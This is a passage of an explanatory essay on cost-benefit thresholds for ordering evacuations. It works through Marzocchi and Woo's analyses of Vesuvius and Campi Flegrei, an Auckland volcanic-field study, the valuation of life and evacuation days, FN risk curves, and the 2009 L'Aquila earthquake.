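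The calculation is circular, though Marzocchi and Woo do not dwell on this. A lower threshold means an earlier order, which gives people more time to leave and raises E, and a higher E justifies a lower threshold. Anyone setting the rule would therefore have to compare the total losses at different thresholds, instead of fixing E first and calculating the threshold from it.

Marzocchi and Woo also say that the threshold should rise if many people refuse to go. This follows from their formula because C includes R for all N people, whether they leave or not. Counting R is right for people caught on the road, who lose their days at home and may die anyway. People who refuse to go would leave the threshold unchanged only if they lost no days, but most shops and workplaces in an evacuated town close, so they would probably lose much of R too.

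Different groups can also have different thresholds. Frail people are more likely to die from breathing ash or from heart failure, so their E is higher and they should leave earlier. Visitors have homes and jobs elsewhere, so they lose less from a false alarm and should also leave at a lower probability.

### The outer zone at Vesuvius

Some volcanologists wanted the emergency plan for Vesuvius to cover an eruption like the one that destroyed Pompeii, which would reach well beyond the red zone. Marzocchi and Woo concluded that evacuating this outer area might never be justified, however certain an eruption became.

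Only about one in ten of the eruptions that threaten the red zone would be large enough to threaten the outer one. Instruments could not show in advance how large an eruption would be, so even if an eruption were certain, the chance of one that large would be about 10%. The outer zone's threshold is 0.01/E, where E is the fraction of its people whom an evacuation would save. The threshold falls below 10% only if E is more than 10%, which Marzocchi and Woo thought unlikely because flows weaken with distance and people further away are less likely to obey an order to leave.

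Their conclusion depends heavily on V being 800,000 euros, which they call a minimum. Doubling V would halve the required share to 5%. The conclusion also depends on scientists remaining unable to predict an eruption's size. If a new measurement raised the chance of a great eruption from one in ten to one in three, the outer zone would qualify with E at 3%.

### Map cells at Campi Flegrei

The next eruption at Campi Flegrei could start at many points across the caldera, so the evacuation zone can't be drawn around a single crater. Marzocchi and Woo divided the area into one-kilometre squares and estimated the probability that a pyroclastic flow would reach each square in the next month. Everybody in a square that is hit would probably die, so E is about 1 and the threshold is 1%. The evacuation zone consists of all the squares where the probability is above 1%.

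The 1% threshold for a square at Campi Flegrei and the 10% threshold for the Vesuvius red zone give the same protection, because each corresponds to a 1% risk of death for a resident who stays. The Vesuvius threshold is the probability of an eruption that kills a tenth of the people who stay, while the Campi Flegrei threshold is the probability of a flow that kills everyone it reaches.

Marzocchi and Woo calculate the probability that a pyroclastic flow will reach a square by multiplying the chances of a chain of events: unrest, magma causing the unrest, magma reaching the surface, an eruption at a given place and of a given size, a pyroclastic flow, and the flow reaching the square. Their illustrative chance of an eruption in a quiet month is 0.08%. They raised it to 20% for an imagined crisis with nearly all the warning signs below Monte Nuovo, the site of the last eruption, in 1538. The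 resulting zone differed from the one that past eruptions alone would suggest.

On these figures, about 44% of eruptions would produce a flow. In the imagined crisis, the chance of a flow somewhere in the caldera is therefore about 9% in a month, and a square qualifies for evacuation if at least one flow in nine would reach it. Even a square that every flow would hit could not qualify until the monthly chance of an eruption passed about 2.3%. Marzocchi and Woo note that waiting longer before evacuating anyone is justified when the danger is spread over many possible vents.

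However, the maps show the risk for one month, while the 1% threshold is based on the cost of three months away. If the risk stayed the same from month to month, one month's risk should be compared with one month's cost, and the threshold would be 0.33%. The 1% figure is correct only if people have to stay away for three months and nearly all the danger falls in the first.

### Waiting for one more bulletin

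Even if the probability in the latest bulletin is above the threshold, officials may want to wait for the next bulletin in case the danger has peaked. Marzocchi and Woo compare two expected losses.

Leaving now is a mistake if the threat then declines. The expected cost of this mistake is the probability of a decline multiplied by C. Waiting is a mistake if the threat rises, because more people will still be in the zone when the volcano erupts. If U_now is the share left behind after an immediate order, and U_next the share left behind after an order at the next bulletin, the expected cost of waiting is the probability of a rise multiplied by (U_next − U_now) × L. Officials should order the evacuation now if

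U_next − U_now > O × C/L,

where O is the probability of a decline divided by the probability of a rise. If both are equally likely and C/L is 0.1, officials should go ahead when waiting would leave at least another 10% of the population behind. If a rise is four times as likely as a decline, 2.5% is enough. Marzocchi and Woo expected traffic jams around Naples to make delay dangerous, so officials there should usually act as soon as the probability crosses the threshold.

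This rule makes two simplifications, one that favors leaving early and one that favors waiting. The first is to assume that any rise in the threat leads to an eruption. If a rise meant only a 20% chance of an eruption, the benefit of leaving early would be a fifth as large, and the required difference would go up from 10% to 50%. The second is to assume that an evacuation started just before the threat declines would still last the full three months. If people could go home after a week, the loss from that mistake would be only 7/90 as large. With both corrections, the required difference is about 4%, so the advice to act promptly still holds, provided that officials are willing to send people home quickly.

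This is a one-step version of the earthquake problem Molchan and Kagan described, in which today's choice affects later losses. Waiting is worth more when forecasts improve quickly, as hurricane forecasts do.

### The case for a rule made in calm times

In emergency exercises near Naples and Auckland, Marzocchi and Woo saw that some volcanologists tended to call for evacuation only once the probability was reasonably high. They find this understandable, because a scientist who causes a false alarm risks public blame. A resident might find a 5% chance of a pyroclastic flow intolerable, but a scientist would hardly regard it as evidence that one is coming. Woo (2009), in *Application of Catastrophe Risk Modelling to Evacuation Public Policy*, saw the same reluctance in December 2004, when seismologists had evidence of a great earthquake in the Indian Ocean but hesitated to warn of a tsunami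 without observations from the sea. By contrast, the volcanologists at Tungurahua in Ecuador gave an early alert in 1999 and lost some credibility as a result.

Agreeing on the threshold during a quiet period should reduce this pressure. Outsiders can examine the figures before anyone's home is at stake, and after a false alarm, an inquiry can trace how officials reached the decision. Marzocchi and Woo also want the public to understand that false alarms happen because the authorities value people's lives highly.

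The most obvious objection is that nobody knows the eruption probability well enough. Marzocchi and Woo describe their Campi Flegrei inputs as purely indicative, and the caldera has not erupted since 1538. Officials can act despite this uncertainty, because the expected loss depends on the average probability. If half of a panel estimates 2% and half 20%, the average is 11%, and the rule for Vesuvius would call for evacuation. But replacing one expert with another who gives a higher or lower estimate could move the average across the threshold, however exactly the rule accounts for costs.

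A second difficulty is who decides. Marzocchi and Woo split the work between scientists and officials much as Molchan did, and leave political considerations to the officials. But once the threshold is public, a panel choosing between estimates of 9% and 11% knows that it is also choosing whether hundreds of thousands of people leave home. Fear of blame could then distort the estimate, and this would be harder to detect than in an open argument about whether to evacuate. Officials could reduce this risk by treating the threshold as a default they may override if they publish their reasons, but that would give up some of the protection from pressure that a fixed rule is meant to provide.

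### Campi Flegrei in 2025 and 2026

Italy revised its alert levels for Campi Flegrei in October 2025. The Civil Protection Department's *Table of alert levels for the activity status of the Phlegraean Fields* (2025) describes the probability of an eruption only in words and sets no numerical threshold. The department's companion *Table outlining the key actions to implement during the operational phases* (2025) lists who leaves and when.

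| Alert level | State of the volcano | Probability of an eruption | Expected duration | Who leaves because of the eruption risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Quiescent | Very low | Not definable | Nobody |
| Yellow | Low unrest | Low | Not definable | Nobody |
| Yellow | Medium unrest | Medium-low | Not definable | Nobody |
| Orange | High unrest | Medium | Weeks to years | Hospitals, prisons and volunteers |
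| Orange | Very high unrest | Medium-high | Weeks to years | Hospitals, prisons and volunteers |
| Red | Pre-eruptive | Very high | Hours or days | Everyone in the red zone |

Moving hospital patients out early fits Marzocchi and Woo's advice on frail people. The rest of the plan is further from their method. It has a fixed red zone with about 500,000 residents, and a general evacuation starts only when the probability is "very high". Keeping that many people away for three months would mean 45 million person-days of evacuation, which would cost about 4 billion euros at 89 euros a day. If "very high" means 50%, and the eruption would kill a tenth of those who stayed, waiting for that level implies a w of 1,800 person-days. This counts one death as about five years of one person's evacuation, while Marzocchi and Woo counted it as 25 years.

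Timing may be a bigger problem than the weight. According to the Civil Protection Department's *The National Emergency Planning for volcanic risk in the Phlegraean Fields*, clearing the red zone takes 72 hours: 12 to prepare, 48 for people to leave at a steady pace and 12 as a safety margin. Yet the department expects the red level to last only hours or days. If the volcano erupted 36 hours after the order, about half the residents would still be in the zone. The official annex to the new levels, *Aggiornamento dei livelli di allerta per lo stato di attività del vulcano* (2025), also warns that the alert may have to jump straight to red from any other level. This is Marzocchi and Woo's sudden path, on which evacuation saves the fewest lives.

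Scientists advise, but politicians make the largest decisions. The Civil Protection Department sets the alert level after consulting the Major Risks Commission, a panel of experts, and only the prime minister can declare the pre-alarm and alarm phases. A working group that included members of the commission drafted the new alert levels between June 2024 and January 2025. The commission reviewed them in March and had the yellow and orange levels each split in two, but the probabilities were still expressed in words rather than numbers.

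The alert has been yellow since 2012. The department's page *Phlegraean Fields* lists the volcano as in medium unrest, the upper half of yellow under the new system. The ground has been rising since 2005. The Osservatorio Vesuviano's *Campi Flegrei Bollettino Settimanale* (2025) reported uplift of about 20 millimetres a month in late October 2025 and 178 earthquakes located in one week. The observatory's bulletin of 1 December 2026 reports uplift of about 10 millimetres a month since February and 61 earthquakes in the latest week, with nothing to suggest a significant change in the short term.

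On 31 July 2026, between those two bulletins, a magnitude 4.7 earthquake struck the area. The alert table lists a maximum magnitude of 4.5 for medium unrest, and magnitudes of 4.5 to 5 for very high unrest, two levels up. Officials weigh earthquakes together with uplift and gas, so one earthquake does not necessarily change the level, but the table does not show how much weight to give it. Giuseppe De Natale, a former director of the observatory speaking in a personal capacity, told Limoncelli (2026), in *Campi Flegrei, esperto avverte*, that pressure in the volcanic system has been growing since 1950 and that the risk of an eruption is growing with it. Long-term risk can rise while the observatory's short-term outlook remains calm, and a numerical threshold would require somebody to combine the two.

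A threshold set in advance would also require the public to know whose probability estimate will be used. In *Bradyseism in the Campi Flegrei area*, the Italian geophysics institute OGS backed INGV in stressing that a preliminary study in the news was a research hypothesis, not a prediction. The Civil Protection Department's *Q&A about volcanic risk and bradyseism in the Phlegraean Fields* points out that long periods of unrest in calderas often end without an eruption, as they did at Campi Flegrei in the 1970s and 1980s.

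Preparations have continued without a numerical probability threshold. The authorities began a national evacuation exercise in October 2024 and completed it in November 2025, and Cronaca Flegrea's *Piano di evacuazione* (2026) reported new mobile barriers at road junctions between Pozzuoli and Lago Patria. At the orange alert level, residents can choose to leave and receive a state grant, so each household will have to weigh the risk of staying against the days away from home. The official wording gives them little help, because it describes the probability of an eruption as "medium" without giving a figure. If "medium" means 1% over three months, leaving is worthwhile only for a household that considers one death at least as bad as about 250 years away from home, again assuming that an eruption would kill a tenth of those who stay. If it means 10%, the threshold falls to about 25 years.

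## Auckland: how many days of evacuation a life is worth

Marzocchi and Woo's thresholds for Naples assume one value for a life and one length of evacuation. In *Cost-benefit analysis for evacuation decision-support*, Wild, Bebbington and colleagues (2023) varied both for Auckland and mapped the evacuation zone for each combination. Auckland's 1.6 million people live on a volcanic field. Eruptions there usually open a new vent, so officials have to estimate where an eruption will happen as well as whether it will.

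### Four thresholds

The researchers divided the city into 500-metre squares and estimated the chance that a person who stayed in each square would die. They used an event tree, a chain of probabilities like the one for Campi Flegrei. Nobody has recorded the run-up to an Auckland eruption, so they ran the tree on an invented one, the Birkenhead scenario. In it, 901 earthquakes occur over 15 days, starting 29 kilometres down and getting shallower, before the eruption begins. For each day, they mapped the squares where the chance of death was above the threshold.

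Wild and colleagues put the cost of a day away at about NZ$262 per person. This combines Auckland's output per head, NZ$72,000 a year, with housing costs of NZ$100 a day for each of the 65% of evacuees who could not stay with friends or relatives. They valued a life at either NZ$4.46 million, the transport ministry's figure, or NZ$1.8 million, which is 25 years of output per head. Dividing each value by the cost of a day away gives w.

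| Value of a life | Time away | Published threshold | w in person-days | Threshold if E = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NZ$4.46 million | 3 months | 0.826% | 17,000 | 0.54% |
| NZ$4.46 million | 1 month | 0.275% | 17,000 | 0.18% |
| NZ$1.8 million | 3 months | 2.046% | 6,900 | 1.33% |
| NZ$1.8 million | 1 month | 0.682% | 6,900 | 0.44% |

Tripling the time away triples the risk of death needed to justify evacuation, but doesn't change w, the number of person-days a death counts as. If anyone who stays in a suburb has a 1% chance of dying, its residents should leave for a month whether w is 6,900 (19 years) or 17,000 (47 years). If they would be away for three months, they should leave at the higher value but stay at the lower one.

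The last column concerns E, the share of people whom the order would save. Wild and colleagues set it at 0.65, because 35% of Aucklanders surveyed expected to leave before any order. But they counted everyone's lost days against the order, including those of people who would have left anyway. If we exclude early leavers from both the lives saved and the days lost, E becomes 1 and every threshold falls by about a third. An official who used the published thresholds would in effect be counting a death as equal to 11,000 or 4,500 person-days, rather than 17,000 or 6,900.

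If no eruption follows an evacuation, one month away probably suits Auckland better than three. Magma there seems to rise from the base of the crust in about 9 to 35 days without stalling, so if an eruption hasn't started within a month of the evacuation, it probably won't. Emergency managers had earlier suggested six months, the length of the 1973 Heimaey eruption in Iceland, but the length of an eruption is a poor guide to the length of a false alarm.

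### Where the evacuation zone went

The lowest threshold gave the largest zone, as expected. With the event tree's default settings, the zones for the three lower thresholds spread into districts far from the earthquakes as the eruption approached. They should have shrunk, because the earthquakes show more clearly where the vent will open as an eruption nears.

The default gives the earthquakes half the weight in locating the vent and spreads the other half across the whole field. Every district therefore has a small risk that grows as an eruption becomes more likely. *Short-Term Eruption Forecasting for Crisis Decision-Support in the Auckland Volcanic Field* (Wild, Bebbington and Lindsay, 2022) had already reported this problem. In its version of the model, a 31% chance of an eruption was enough to put the entire field over a threshold of 1.43%, wherever the earthquakes were.

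In the 2023 study, the weight on the earthquakes rose from 0.1 to 0.9 as their number grew. The zones then stayed around the unrest and settled about ten days before the eruption, although the one for the lowest threshold grew briefly on the day before that. A high w therefore requires a more accurate forecast. It lowers the threshold so far that the decision depends on small probabilities in places with no apparent unrest, which are the hardest to estimate.

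Wild and colleagues also calculated what value of a life would justify a given evacuation zone. Under Auckland's contingency plan, officials would evacuate everyone within 5 kilometres of the area where the vent might open, but the plan doesn't define that area. If officials draw it to have a 50% chance of containing the vent, the risk at the edge of the zone on the day before the eruption is about 1.1%, which implies a value of NZ$3.3 million per life, or 34 years of evacuation per death. If they draw it for a 95% chance, the risk at the edge is 0.033%, and the implied value is NZ$113 million, or nearly 1,200 years. Officials could easily choose between these probabilities on geological grounds without realising that they were also setting the value of a life.

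### Setting the casualty weight

New Zealand has changed its official value of a life several times. In the 1980s its National Roads Board used NZ$235,000, the average road victim's lost future earnings. At that value, crash barriers down the middle of Auckland's motorways failed the cost-benefit test, although the public was angry about head-on collisions. *The value of safety improvements* (2023), by the New Zealand economics institute NZIER, points out that this method ignores what being alive is worth to the person and gives no guide to the value of children and retired people. A multiple of GDP per head, such as the 25 years of GDP per head used in the Auckland study, gives every life the same value, but it is still based on what people produce.

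The main alternative is willingness to pay. If 10,000 people would each pay NZ$446 to escape a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, together they would pay NZ$4.46 million to prevent one death on average. This sum is the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate it from the extra wages in dangerous jobs, from what people spend on safety equipment, or from surveys. *Value of statistical life* (2026), guidance from the Australian government's Office of Impact Analysis, notes evidence that people say in surveys they would pay more than they do in practice.

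The surveys have other weaknesses too. In one from around 1990, researchers asked New Zealanders in five different ways and got five answers, from NZ$1.4 million to NZ$2.3 million, after discarding about half the responses. Officials settled on NZ$2 million and raised it each year in line with an index of wages or labour costs. In a newer survey, researchers asked what people would pay into a government programme to prevent one death a year. NZTA's *Monetised benefits and costs manual (MBCM) parameter values* gives the average answer as NZ$4.30. This comes to NZ$16.9 million when multiplied by the number of adults and NZ$8.1 million when multiplied by the number of households. Nobody could tell whether people had answered for themselves or for their household, so NZTA took the midpoint, NZ$12.5 million. NZIER warns that questions about a worthy programme can inflate the answers, because people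 enjoy the thought of contributing and overlook their budgets.

The Treasury's *CBAx tool user guidance* (2024) records that the new values replaced the old value of NZ$4.4 million in December 2023, four months after the Auckland study came out. By February 2026, inflation had raised the midpoint to NZ$16.6 million and the low estimate to NZ$10.8 million, according to the New Zealand Treasury (2026).

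A third method counts days instead of money. Someone with 40 years left to live loses 14,600 days by dying. If a day away from home were as bad as losing a day of life, w would be 14,600. If it were half as bad, w would be 29,200.

| Basis for the casualty weight | w in person-days | Threshold for 3 months away |
|---|---|---|
| 25 years of output per head | 6,900 | 2.0% |
| 40 years of life, a day away as bad as a lost day | 14,600 | 0.96% |
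| Willingness to pay, value in the study | 17,000 | 0.83% |
| 40 years of life, a day away half as bad | 29,200 | 0.48% |
| Willingness to pay, Treasury's low estimate | 41,000 | 0.34% |
| Willingness to pay, Treasury's midpoint | 63,000 | 0.22% |

E stays at 0.65 in all six rows. The last two rows use the study's day cost. Prices and wages have risen since the study, so those two rows overstate w somewhat.

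Counting days is a useful check on the money figures. A person with 40 years left has about 14,600 days to live, so w = 6,900 implies that a day away is worse than losing two days of life, which is hard to believe of most evacuations. The Australian guidance discounts future years at 3% a year, so its value of a life (A$5.9 million) is only about 23 times its value of a life-year (A$253,000). The same discounting would reduce the 14,600 days to about 8,500, which is still more than 6,900. That value, the lowest in the table, is probably too low for everyone except the old.

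Age is also the main objection to this method. A person with ten years left would have a quarter of the weight and four times the threshold, so officials would order a retirement home to leave later than a school facing the same danger. The Australian guidance gives older people's lives a lower value. The New Zealand Treasury uses one value for all ages, and Marzocchi and Woo also want one minimum value for everybody, for fairness. Agencies also value life-years inconsistently. Fonseka, in *When a life year costs $43k or $407,000, depending on the department*, reports a ninefold spread within the New Zealand government, from a study that the drug company GSK paid for.

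### What a lost day costs

The cost of an evacuation day needs the same care, because w is a ratio. The NZ$4.46 million version values a life by willingness to pay, which covers everything people value about being alive, but values a day by output per head, which covers only what they produce. It therefore counts the full worth of life but leaves out the distress of evacuation, which makes w too high. The NZ$1.8 million version at least measures both the life and the day by output.

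Wild and colleagues accept that their day cost omits stress and the loss of community. The Australian guidance values a life-year at A$253,000, or about A$690 a day, and reduces this for ill health using disability weights, such as 0.3 for an amputated foot. If a day in a shelter were as bad as a day with an amputated foot, distress would add about A$210 a day, nearly as much as everything the Auckland study counted. The guidance warns against applying the value of a life to scales of happiness or life satisfaction, so this rough estimate shows only that distress could plausibly be as large as the lost output.

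Lost output ranges from almost nothing for someone who can work from a cousin's spare room to everything for someone who works in a closed shop. Other losses do not depend on the number of evacuees. The zone in the Birkenhead scenario includes Auckland's port, which contributes about NZ$1.4 billion a year to the economy, and closing it for three months could cost up to NZ$350 million. With 10,000 evacuees, this would raise the 0.83% threshold to about 2%. With 320,000, the highest figure in PreventionWeb's *How long would it take to escape Auckland* for a fairly well-located vent, the threshold would barely change. Because the threshold now depends on the number of evacuees, people who live near the port have to accept more risk if they have few neighbours. Wild and colleagues doubt that this is fair.

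The cost of an evacuation also depends on when it begins. Bonadonna, Asgary and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing the effectiveness and the economic impact of evacuation*, studied Vulcano, an Italian island with about 800 winter residents and 22,000 to 28,000 visitors a month at the height of summer. An evacuation of three to six months would cost the island's tourist industry 78–88% of a year's turnover if it began in June, but only 2–7% if it began in November. The islanders' threshold for evacuating should therefore be much higher in June. The difference is smaller for Italy as a whole, since many of the tourists would spend their money at other Italian resorts.

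The June figure also creates a conflict of interest. Hotel owners bear most of the cost of an evacuation, but their guests and seasonal staff share the danger if everyone stays. If officials used a day cost that included the whole season's takings, they would be leaving those people at greater risk for the owners' benefit.

### Limits on risk, and the refusal to price lives

That conflict is the best argument for a fixed limit on individual risk. Marzocchi and Woo use the example of underground miners to argue that it is grossly unfair to make one group bear an excessive risk, however much the national economy gains. When costs and benefits are added together, small gains to many people can outweigh a large danger to a few. A fixed limit prevents this, and nobody can use lost hotel income as a reason to set it aside in a crisis.

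Land-use planners in New Zealand and Australia treat a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable. Safety regulators often set a second, much lower limit, below which they require no further reduction in risk. According to the consultancy Risktec, a risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it brings some benefit and if reducing it further is impracticable or the cost of doing so is grossly disproportionate.

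Wild and colleagues mention the planning limit as a possible alternative for evacuations. Applied day by day, it would mean keeping 10,000 people away for a year to prevent one death. That makes w 3.65 million, over 200 times the higher value in their study. The limit is reasonable for deciding where to build, because a new house can usually go somewhere else at little cost, but it is much harder to defend for people who already live in the danger zone. Unlike the miners, most of them both face the danger and keep the days at home in return. A limit above the cost-benefit threshold, to protect staff and others who don't share in the gains, seems easier to justify.

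Limits on individual risk also don't account for how many people die together. On the day before the Birkenhead eruption, each person outside the evacuation zone faced a fairly small risk, but there were so many people that the expected number of deaths was still between about 300 and 1,800, depending on how the researchers drew the zone. Regulators who worry about this use frequency-number (FN) curves, which plot how often accidents kill n or more people. They draw a limit line and reject any activity whose curve rises above it. *Safety Standards*, a textbook from the Dutch university TU Delft, gives the line as C/n^α. An accident ten times as deadly has to be ten times as rare if α = 1, and a hundred times as rare if α = 2. Willy Aspinall, a specialist in volcanic risk, produced the first such curves for a volcano during the crisis on Montserrat.

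Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN-Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, objected that these lines lead to inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj (2023), in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander*, illustrate the problem with a limit of 1/n:

- One system kills 10 people once every 10 years, and another kills 100 people once a century. Each just meets the limit.
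- If each is only just tolerable alone, the pair should be only just tolerable against the combined limit, 2/n.
- Accidents with 10 or more deaths now happen 0.11 times a year, and the combined limit allows 0.2. The pair therefore reaches only 55% of its limit, although neither system has become any safer.

The problem is that the test's result depends only on the point where the curve comes closest to the line. Høj's *F-N Criterion lines* shows two systems that just touch the same line, although one kills 7.5 times as many people on average. If officials used such a line to decide whether to evacuate, the decision could depend on whether they assessed two neighbouring towns together or separately. Evans and Verlander recommend minimising average harm instead. This seems right, though it doesn't settle how much harm a large disaster does compared with many small ones.

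A more radical objection is that nobody should weigh lives against days at all. Wild and colleagues give the Kantian version, in which people are ends in themselves and putting a price on their lives denies their dignity. A death is also final, and no number of days at home for other people makes up for it.

NZIER replies that everybody trades safety against convenience, even when crossing a road, and that these values apply to small risks shared among many people, not to a known person facing certain death. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff argues that anyone who accepts that a safety measure could be too expensive needs some way to tell when it is. Refusing any such trade in Auckland would mean emptying the city permanently, since the volcanic field could erupt in any year. The Kantian objection has more force against officials who choose w for other people without asking them. Stating w in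 days makes it easier to ask, because residents can then judge, without putting a price on anyone, how many years of evacuation they would accept to prevent one death among them.

### Two hundred deaths at once

The linear model gives a death the same weight whether or not people die together. Many people feel, with good reason, that 200 deaths in one night are worse than 200 separate ones. A village that loses a fifth of its people may also lose its doctor, its school and the relatives who would have looked after the orphans, which would not happen if the same number of deaths were spread across a country.

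One way to include the difference is to let the harm from n deaths grow as n^α, which Høj shows is equivalent to an FN line of slope α. With α = 2, each of the 200 deaths counts 200 times, and w rises from 17,000 to 3.4 million. Høj finds that with α = 2 and 7 million Swiss francs per life, an accident with 1,000 deaths would count as a loss of about 7 trillion francs, while the world's yearly output is below 100 trillion. An exponent of 1.2 multiplies w by 2.9 for 200 deaths, which would cut the village's threshold to about a third.

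Even the milder version can lead officials to save fewer lives. Suppose they can either prevent a 1% chance of 200 deaths, which is two deaths on average, or prevent three separate deaths for certain. With the extra weight, the first option scores 5.8 and the second scores 3, so they choose the first and lose one more life on average. The families of the three might reasonably ask why their relatives counted for less because they would have died separately. Høj advises estimating the indirect losses of a large disaster and adding them explicitly. This counts every death equally and requires anyone who wants a higher weight to name the further harm that justifies it.

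### The ninetieth day away

The same difficulty applies to days of evacuation, which may not all do equal harm. Most people can absorb a single lost day. By the third month savings run out, small firms fail and children have missed a term of school, so the later days may well do more harm than the early ones. But the early days include packing, travelling and finding somewhere to sleep, and after a while some evacuees find other work.

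Later days of evacuation also cost less on Vulcano, because the tourist season is over by then. If the 78% is for three months from June and the 88% for six, the second three months add only 10% of a year's turnover to the loss.

If each day in the second and third months counts as twice the loss of a day in the first, a three-month evacuation counts as five times the loss of its first month, and the 0.83% threshold rises to about 1.4%. If each later day counts half as much as a day in the first month, the threshold falls to 0.55%. Either change is smaller than the gap between the two values of a life in the Auckland study, so the assumption that every day counts equally is probably not the weakest part of the model for the decision to leave.

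A change in the cost of being away matters more for the decision to return, which officials may review every week. If the cost of a week away doubles after the first month, the weekly risk of death that justifies staying away doubles too. People should then go home at a level of risk that was high enough to justify leaving in the first month.

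## L'Aquila 2009: a raised risk that was still too low for evacuation

Researchers tested their thresholds for Auckland and Campi Flegrei on imagined crises, but L'Aquila, a city in the Apennines of central Italy, faced a real one. The danger rose for three months, nobody ordered a general evacuation, and an earthquake killed 309 people. Marzocchi and two colleagues then calculated whether the city should have been evacuated.

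### Three months of tremors

Small earthquakes became more frequent around L'Aquila in January 2009, and some schools evacuated their buildings. In February Gioacchino Giuliani, a technician at a nearby physics laboratory, began predicting larger earthquakes from measurements of radon gas. At least two of these predictions were false alarms that led some people to leave their towns. Jordan (2013), in *Lessons of L'Aquila for Operational Earthquake Forecasting*, found no hard evidence that Giuliani had passed on a valid prediction of the main shock.

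On 31 March the Civil Protection Department brought its Major Risks Commission to L'Aquila. In a wiretapped call beforehand, the department's head, Guido Bertolaso, told a local official that the meeting was "more of a media operation", meant to reassure the public. The commission concluded that a run of small earthquakes is not a sure sign of a large one, which was correct but left out that the risk had risen. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, who was not a seismologist, had gone much further at a press conference before the meeting, saying "there is no danger, because there is an ongoing discharge of energy". He was wrong, because a magnitude 6.3 earthquake releases about as much energy as 2,800 earthquakes of magnitude 4, so a swarm of small ones relieves very little of the strain.

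Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 earthquake shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini debated with his wife and their nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outdoors, the local custom after tremors. He remembered the official assurances and persuaded them to stay inside. At 3:32 a.m. the magnitude 6.3 earthquake brought down their apartment building, killing his wife, his daughter and five other people.

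The government then appointed ten scientists from nine countries, with Jordan as chair, to an International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting (ICEF). ICEF (2011) estimated that the earthquake also injured at least 1,500 people, displaced more than 65,000 and left about 20,000 buildings destroyed or uninhabitable.

### From a forecast to a risk of death

Van Stiphout, Wiemer and Marzocchi (2010), in *When are mitigation actions warranted*, combined earthquake forecasts with the cost-benefit test that Marzocchi had helped develop for volcanoes. They had outlined the method a year earlier in a conference abstract, *Time-Dependent Risk Estimation and Cost-Benefit Analysis for Mitigation Actions* (2009). It has four steps:

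1. Use the recent record of small earthquakes to forecast the chance of a larger one.
2. Convert this into a chance of strong shaking at each site, allowing for the soil, since soft ground amplifies shaking.
3. Estimate how many people would die at each level of shaking, given the types of building there.
4. Compare the expected loss of life with the cost of moving people out.

Their conclusion was that evacuation is rarely cost-effective, and that future measures should target the weakest buildings and those on the poorest soil.

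Gulia, Tormann and colleagues (2016), in *Short-term probabilistic earthquake risk assessment considering time-dependent b values*, repeated the exercise with newer models of shaking and casualties. They estimated that an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 or more strikes the area about once in 1,200 years, or a chance of about 0.0002% a day. (They print 0.002%, but that would mean one every 137 years.) Just before the main shock, standard models of how earthquakes cluster put the chance at 0.005% to 0.01% a day, about 20 to 45 times the average.

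For the third step, Gulia and colleagues placed the earthquake directly beneath the city, added 0.45 of a point on the intensity scale for soft soil, and assumed that 80% of residents were at home. They looked only at the most vulnerable class of building, with walls of dry stone, clay, adobe or mud. For the fourth step, they valued a life at $1 million and put the cost of evacuation at $20, $50 or $500 per person per day.

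Those costs make w 50,000, 20,000 or 2,000 person-days. A day away is worthwhile when pF exceeds 1/w, where F is the fraction of those staying whom the earthquake would kill. Each forecast of p therefore implies a minimum F above which leaving is worthwhile.

| Forecast for the next day | Chance of magnitude 6.3 or more | F needed at $20 a day | F needed at $50 a day | F needed at $500 a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
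| Long-term average | 0.0002% | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| Clustering models, upper figure | 0.01% | 20% | 50% | Impossible |
| Clustering plus the changing mix of sizes | 0.45% | 0.44% | 1.1% | 11% |

"Impossible" means that the losses from leaving would outweigh the expected benefit even if the earthquake killed everybody who stayed. The last row comes from a newer and more contested kind of forecast.

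For the city as a whole, F was roughly 0.5%, far below 20%. This estimate divides the 309 deaths by the 65,000 people displaced, a rough stand-in for the number at risk. With w at 20,000, the threshold for a day away is then about 1%, a hundred times the clustering models' highest figure. The true F for people indoors was probably higher, because some residents had already gone outside. PreventionWeb's *Ten years after the 6 April 2009 L'Aquila earthquake* suggests that the toll could have been much higher had the foreshocks not warned people. But even if F were three times as high, the threshold would still be more than 30 times the forecast.

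### A large increase in a very small risk

On these figures, the swarm raised an average resident's chance of dying in a large earthquake on a given day from about one in 90 million to one in two million. The relative increase is alarming, but the absolute risk is still so small that preventing one death by evacuating the city would have taken about 2.1 million person-days, or nearly 5,800 person-years, away from home. Even the highest weight in the Auckland comparison was only 63,000 person-days per death.

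Jordan estimates that the chance of a large earthquake rose perhaps as much as a hundredfold, more than in Gulia and colleagues' standard models. Even then, it would be only about 0.02% a day. Jordan also estimates that, a week before the earthquake, an alarm was over 100 times more likely to be false than a decision not to raise one was to miss an earthquake. If an authority evacuated L'Aquila on every day with a 0.01% risk, people would spend 10,000 days, or 27 years, away from home for each large earthquake that struck during an evacuation.

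Not evacuating the city was therefore a good decision with a terrible outcome. Evacuating L'Aquila because of Giuliani's radon readings would have been a bad decision even though it would have saved hundreds of lives, because the method had no validated record and the next town to rely on it would probably have been less lucky. A single earthquake is little evidence about whether a forecast of 0.01% was right, since events with that probability do sometimes happen. It is fair to judge officials on what they could have known and how they acted on it.

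By that standard, the reassurance was a bad decision, and would have been even if no earthquake had come. A risk too low to justify evacuating a city may still justify spending a night in the car, and De Bernardinis's statement gave people a false reason not to.

### Sleeping outside and leaving the weakest buildings

Less disruptive actions change the threshold in two ways. People lose less than they would from a full day away, and officials or households can limit the actions to the people in most danger, which raises F.

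With w at 20,000, the threshold for spending the whole day away from a stone house where a fifth of the people inside would die is 0.025%. That is about a fortieth of the figure for the city as a whole. If a night outdoors is a tenth as bad as a full day away and avoids half the day's risk, its threshold is a fifth of the full-day threshold, or 0.005%. The clustering models gave 0.005–0.01% just before the main shock, so people in such a house should have slept outside, although they had no good reason to leave L'Aquila. In a modern building where one person in a thousand would die, the threshold for a night outdoors would be 1%.

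This is sensitive to the assumptions. April nights in the Apennines are cold, and for a frail person a night in a car could be as bad as a full day in a hotel. A family that slept outside every night from New Year's Day until the earthquake would also have spent 95 nights there, equivalent to nearly ten full days away. The local custom of going out after a strong tremor therefore looks sensible, because it limits the discomfort to nights when the risk is highest.

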